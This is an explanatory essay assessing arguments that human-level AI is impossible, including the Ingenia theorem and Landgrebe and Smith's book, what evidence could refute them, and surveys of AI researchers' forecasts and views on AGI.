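Suppose a test gives credit only when all ten digits of an answer are right. If a model gets each digit right half the time, and its errors are independent, it will get only 0.1% of answers right. At 80% accuracy per digit it gets 11% right, and at 95% it gets 60%. Accuracy per digit improves steadily, but the score for whole answers seems to jump. This is a good reason to distrust claims about sudden leaps. However, the model improves on both measures, so the example does not show that progress is an illusion.

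The 2025 puzzle tests support van Rooij and colleagues more directly. Gemini did worse on a river crossing with four or five pairs than on one with 100 pairs and a larger boat, and people would probably struggle with different cases. But the system that took a vote on every move of the Tower of Hanoi showed that engineers can overcome some of these failures.

A machine can also differ from people without being worse than them. A chess program plays unlike any human because it plays better. GPT-4.5 without a persona was easier to identify as a machine, but it was no less capable than the same model with one. Careful tests may always distinguish machines from people, as they can distinguish one person from another. This would support the claim that machines are not human-*like*, but a machine can still be human-*level* if its work is as good as a person's.

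Van Rooij and colleagues also say that AI systems will be wrong in exponentially many situations. Errors can be that numerous and still be too rare for anyone to notice. If 100 bits describe a situation, there are about 10³⁰ possible situations, and a system that was wrong in only one in a billion of them would still be wrong in about 10²¹.

Their claim about the theorem's low standard is weaker still. To meet that standard, a program only has to do something human-like slightly more often than random choice would. There are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible 20-character replies made up of letters and spaces. Even if a trillion of them were things a person might say, a random choice would find one only about twice in 10¹⁷ attempts. If typed conversations made up just 1% of human situations, and a language model replied as a person might in half of them, the model would beat chance by about half a percentage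 point overall, even if it failed at everything else.

A defender could answer that the theorem requires this margin to hold as situations become more complex, which no finite set of tests can show. This is true, but for the same reason, no such tests can show that AI systems fail to meet the standard.

### What would refute the arguments?

Experiments can refute the forecasts that van Rooij and colleagues base on the Ingenia theorem, but not the theorem itself, which is a mathematical result that depends on an unproved assumption about P and NP. The table lists the main arguments and what could count against each.

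| Argument | What would count against it | What a defender could still say |
|---|---|---|
| Lucas | No performance by a machine would | A machine that could do everything a mind can do would be a mind, and no longer a machine in his sense |
| Penrose | An ordinary computer that matched mathematicians in all their work, including the choice of new axioms | Mathematicians have abilities that nobody has tested yet |
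| Fodor | A computer that picked out relevant facts as well as people do | People do it by some other means |
| Landgrebe and Smith | A machine that coped with open-ended work and company about as well as people do | The machine still has no will or understanding |
| van Rooij and colleagues | A system, built within a few decades, that sceptical examiners could not tell from people across many kinds of task | The theorem still holds for arbitrary patterns |
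| Roli and colleagues | No performance would, if the imitation were good enough | The machine has no goals of its own |

Lucas and Roli et al. avoid refutation by making claims about what a machine *is*. These claims may be true, but they give no reason to expect a machine to fail at any particular job. A single success would, however, refute Landgrebe and Smith's prediction, because their definition of AGI allows a machine to qualify by coping about as well as people do. Failures can make their prediction more plausible but can't prove it, since the next machine might succeed.

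Van Rooij and colleagues also take a risk by giving their forecast a period of a few decades. The forecast becomes untestable only if they treat every passed test as too easy. They could prevent this by agreeing in advance on the tests, the number of judges, the time allowed and the passing score. The Finnish researchers did this on a small scale and reported that their own prediction had failed.

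### Have the critics narrowed their claims?

Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion is unchanged, but they now defend it differently. In 2019 they relied on the fact that no existing program could hold anything like a human conversation. By 2024 they were discussing a program that could respond on an enormous range of topics, and they argued that it could not deal with new situations or understand what it wrote. With this defence they can still deny that the program has general intelligence, but they lose much of their original evidence that machines cannot converse.

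Van Rooij and colleagues limited their 2024 forecast to the next few decades, but van Rooij and Guest set no time limit in the 2026 press release from Radboud University. Van Rooij said that training could never bring AI systems to human-level cognition, and Guest said that AI "can never meaningfully replicate human cognition". Current results do not contradict them, because no test has compared a machine with people across everything people do. But tests cover only systems that already exist, so they cannot support a claim about what AI can never do.

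## How have researchers and philosophers received the arguments?

Many AI researchers doubt that current methods will lead to human-level machines, but few say that such machines are impossible. Surveys can make these opinions hard to tell apart, because pollsters usually ask when AGI will arrive or whether a particular method will produce it, and seldom ask whether it is possible at all.

### Doubts about current methods

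The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of the field. About two-thirds were academics and just over half were from North America. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% thought scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

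This figure may be based on far fewer than 475 people, because respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about. Only 31%, or about 147 people, answered the questions on embodied AI (machines that perceive and act in the physical world). AAAI warned that this group was self-selected, and the people who answered the question about AGI may have been too.

Fortune (2025) presented the result as support for LeCun's views. But LeCun objects to a method, as did most of these respondents. More than 60% thought that a system approaching human-like reasoning would have to be at least half "symbolic", meaning it would rely heavily on explicit rules and concepts, as older AI programs did. This is an opinion about how to build such a system, and Dreyfus would have disagreed, because he thought rules were the wrong approach.

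The chapter on embodied AI in the same report accepts part of the critics' diagnosis but not their conclusion. It argues that text leaves out the common sense people take for granted, and that a machine acting in the real world can get this only through interaction. Three-quarters of those who answered agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research. Yet the chapter finds "no intrinsic obstacles" to building embodied machines that match or exceed human performance.

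Some academics also distrust the companies that promise AGI. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Fortune that businesses had "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". That financial interest is a reason to discount the companies' forecasts, but it isn't evidence about whether AGI is possible.

### Forecasts of human-level machines

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the latest round, it invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), about 10% replied, and the analysis covered 1,580 of them. They answered in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026.

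One question was about the year in which there would be a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans. Another was about when machines would be able to take over every occupation. The table shows the combined forecasts from the last three rounds, including the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
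|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could also do every occupation. The second date should therefore be no later than the first, but in the latest round it is 56 years later. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large. The individual dates are clearly unreliable, though both have moved earlier in each of these rounds.

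The sample may also be unrepresentative. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts found its names. People who think the subject is nonsense may have been less likely to reply.

A forecast date for a 50% chance of human-level machines does not show how many respondents think such machines will never exist. If the combined forecast is an average of everyone's probabilities, it could reach 50% even with three in ten respondents giving no chance at all, as long as the others averaged about 71%.

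In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a question that sets a tighter limit. Its panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. The question defined AGI as outperforming a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, a much higher standard than matching a typical human. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* puts the experts' median estimate at an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

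The remaining 20% includes every other outcome, such as a war that stops research, arrival after 2100, or a machine whose status the panel disputes, so the median expert seems to give impossibility a probability well below 20%.

Survey questions that ask what a panel will agree on are easy to misread. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises an earlier report from the same panel for how it interpreted such a question. A panelist might be certain that machines will meet the definition but still give a probability below 100%, because she expects her colleagues to argue about it.

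### How many researchers think AGI is impossible?

In early October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to research on AI, and it allowed them to answer that AGI cannot be built. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks it was not originally trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the results:

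- 3.9% said that AGI cannot be built.
- 22.3% said that it already exists.
- 24.3% expected it within two years, and another 19.4% in three to five years.
- 52.4% said that reaching it requires a fundamental breakthrough.

In an online Cybernews poll of 103 people, more than half thought that AGI required a breakthrough, but only four thought it was impossible. If the respondents had been a random sample of AI researchers, the true share who think AGI is impossible would probably be between about 1% and 10%. The sample was not random, so the uncertainty is greater.

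The best available estimate is therefore that a few per cent of AI researchers believe human-level machines are impossible. Presumably fewer are convinced by a mathematical argument, since some might have other reasons, such as thinking that a machine without feelings could never count as intelligent.

No comparable survey of philosophers appears to exist. The closest substitute is Chalmers's tally of the contributions to the 2012 symposium on his article. He counted only a minority as wholly sceptical of a singularity. But the editors chose the contributors, and someone can reject a singularity without thinking that human-level machines are impossible.

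Some sceptics, such as the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, do not rely on an impossibility proof. On the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Pigliucci described a talk in New York at which Chalmers presented his argument. He complained that Chalmers had not defined his levels of machine intelligence or given reasons for his premises. He also thought that the phrase "absent defeaters" reduced the argument to "X is true (unless something proves X not to be true)".

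These objections are less damaging to the published article, in which Chalmers defines both the levels and the defeaters and defends each premise. Pigliucci also doubted that machines would become intelligent because computers already calculated far faster than people but were nowhere near intelligent. He suspected that human intelligence might not be algorithmic, even though he believed that the physical brain produces it. His observation shows that speed alone does not produce intelligence, but it is weak evidence that no algorithm could, and even weaker now that language models can converse.

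### Who took up Landgrebe and Smith's argument?

Of the several groups that responded to Landgrebe and Smith's book, academic philosophers examined its argument most closely, in a review in *Dialectica* and the 2024 symposium in *Cosmos + Taxis*. *Cosmos + Taxis* is named after the economist Friedrich Hayek's terms for orders that arise by themselves and orders that people design. Hayek doubted that anyone could predict an economy in detail, so the journal was a natural place to discuss the limits of modelling complex systems. An account of the argument on Astral Codex Ten drew the same connection under the heading "The Ghost of Friedrich Hayek".

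The most detailed academic responses, including Rapaport's, were critical, but other philosophers praised the book. Mind Matters' *Computer Takeover Won't Happen, Say a Scientist and Philosopher* (2022) quotes Shannon Vallor of the University of Edinburgh, who found the book's case rigorous and its range of disciplines "truly novel". It also quotes Peter Simons of Trinity College Dublin, who recommended the book to people who fear a machine takeover and to those who might be bringing one about. These endorsements show that the book impressed some serious philosophers, but they contain no assessment of the steps in its argument.

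Mind Matters is a publication of the Discovery Institute, an American think tank best known for promoting intelligent design, the view that living things show signs of having a designer. It asks readers to support its work "in light of the enduring truth of human exceptionalism". It also advertised a talk by Landgrebe and Smith in a webinar series called "Restoring the Sciences", run by the National Association of Scholars.

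The book's conclusion suits this outlet better than its premises do. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, and their argument applies to any complex system, including the weather. Even if the argument succeeded, it would not show that humans have a nonphysical mind or differ from other animals in a way that only a designer could explain.

The reviewer for Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with forecasters and people worried about AI, read Landgrebe and Smith's book in search of the best book-length technical argument against an imminent AI catastrophe. The reviewer admired the research but was "much less convinced" than Landgrebe and Smith would have liked, partly because language models had already mastered syntax and were getting better at meaning. The reviewer also said that arguments about computability had fallen out of favour with many AI researchers, but still found some value in the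 book's points about complexity and thought that many of them applied even more strongly to a singularity than to human-level machines.

### Who took up the Ingenia theorem?

Radboud University, where van Rooij and Guest work, helped publicize the theorem. The Dutch-language technology magazine Computable reported van Rooij's statement that creating AGI with human-level cognition is "impossible" and that pursuing it wastes natural resources. Guest added that people would run out of those resources long before getting close. In the paper, van Rooij and colleagues limited their forecast to the near future, but that limit was missing from the publicity.

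Van Rooij also gave reporters an explanation that is easier to follow than the proof. During a conversation, a person might effortlessly recall and use something she said fifteen minutes ago, or something somebody explained to her half a lifetime ago. This is a good example of human ability, but the proof is not about memory. A reader of the publicity could easily conclude that van Rooij and colleagues had proved that machines cannot remember in this way.

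Their broader aim is to teach people to judge the claims of AI companies critically. Van Rooij compared these claims to a company announcing a machine that would create world peace at the press of a button. She said people would distrust that company and should be equally suspicious of other promises from profit-seeking businesses.

Within psychology, van Rooij and Guest use the theorem to argue against replacing human participants and theorists with AI. A press release from Radboud University lists three mistakes they want psychologists to avoid: treating AI systems as minds, treating predictions as explanations, and trying to automate cognitive science. Guest connects the appeal of automation to psychology's replication crisis, in which researchers could not reproduce many published results. Some psychologists responded by favouring more standardised methods, which seem easier to automate.

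It is hard to tell how many cognitive scientists the proof has persuaded, because a psychologist could accept the last two warnings and still think the theorem irrelevant to AI. By April 2026, the citation database Scopus listed 24 citations of the 2024 paper, but some may come from critics or from people interested only in the paper's advice about theories.

Among computer scientists, Guerzhoy has made the most detailed published objection, but it has not led to a debate with van Rooij and Guest.

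In the AAAI report, a chapter chaired by the computer scientists Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell suggests one reason why AI researchers might ignore such disputes. Unfulfilled promises damaged the field's reputation several times, so many researchers learned to avoid speculating about the future, and philosophers such as Bostrom did so instead. The chapter adds that language models have made some of this speculation relevant to current research, so AI researchers may be becoming less reluctant to speculate.

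### Have singularity theorists replied?

Neither Chalmers nor Bostrom appears to have published a direct reply to Landgrebe and Smith's book or to the Ingenia theorem. Their earlier arguments, such as Chalmers's answer to Plotnitsky, do not address what is new in these works.

Chalmers has written about language models, but mainly about whether they are conscious. In a 2023 essay, he considered it somewhat unlikely that the models of the time were conscious, but he took seriously the possibility that their successors would be. He treats this question as separate from whether a machine can perform as well as a human.

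Researchers who study the singularity now mostly discuss how fast machines could improve. For *AI Researchers’ Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 about what might happen if AI automated AI research. The interviewees came from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and universities such as Princeton and Stanford. People who take this possibility seriously have little reason to spend time on a proof they think experience will soon refute. But forecasts don't address the reasoning in the impossibility arguments. The most detailed replies have come from Rapaport, Simon and Guerzhoy, who criticise those arguments without arguing that a singularity will happen.
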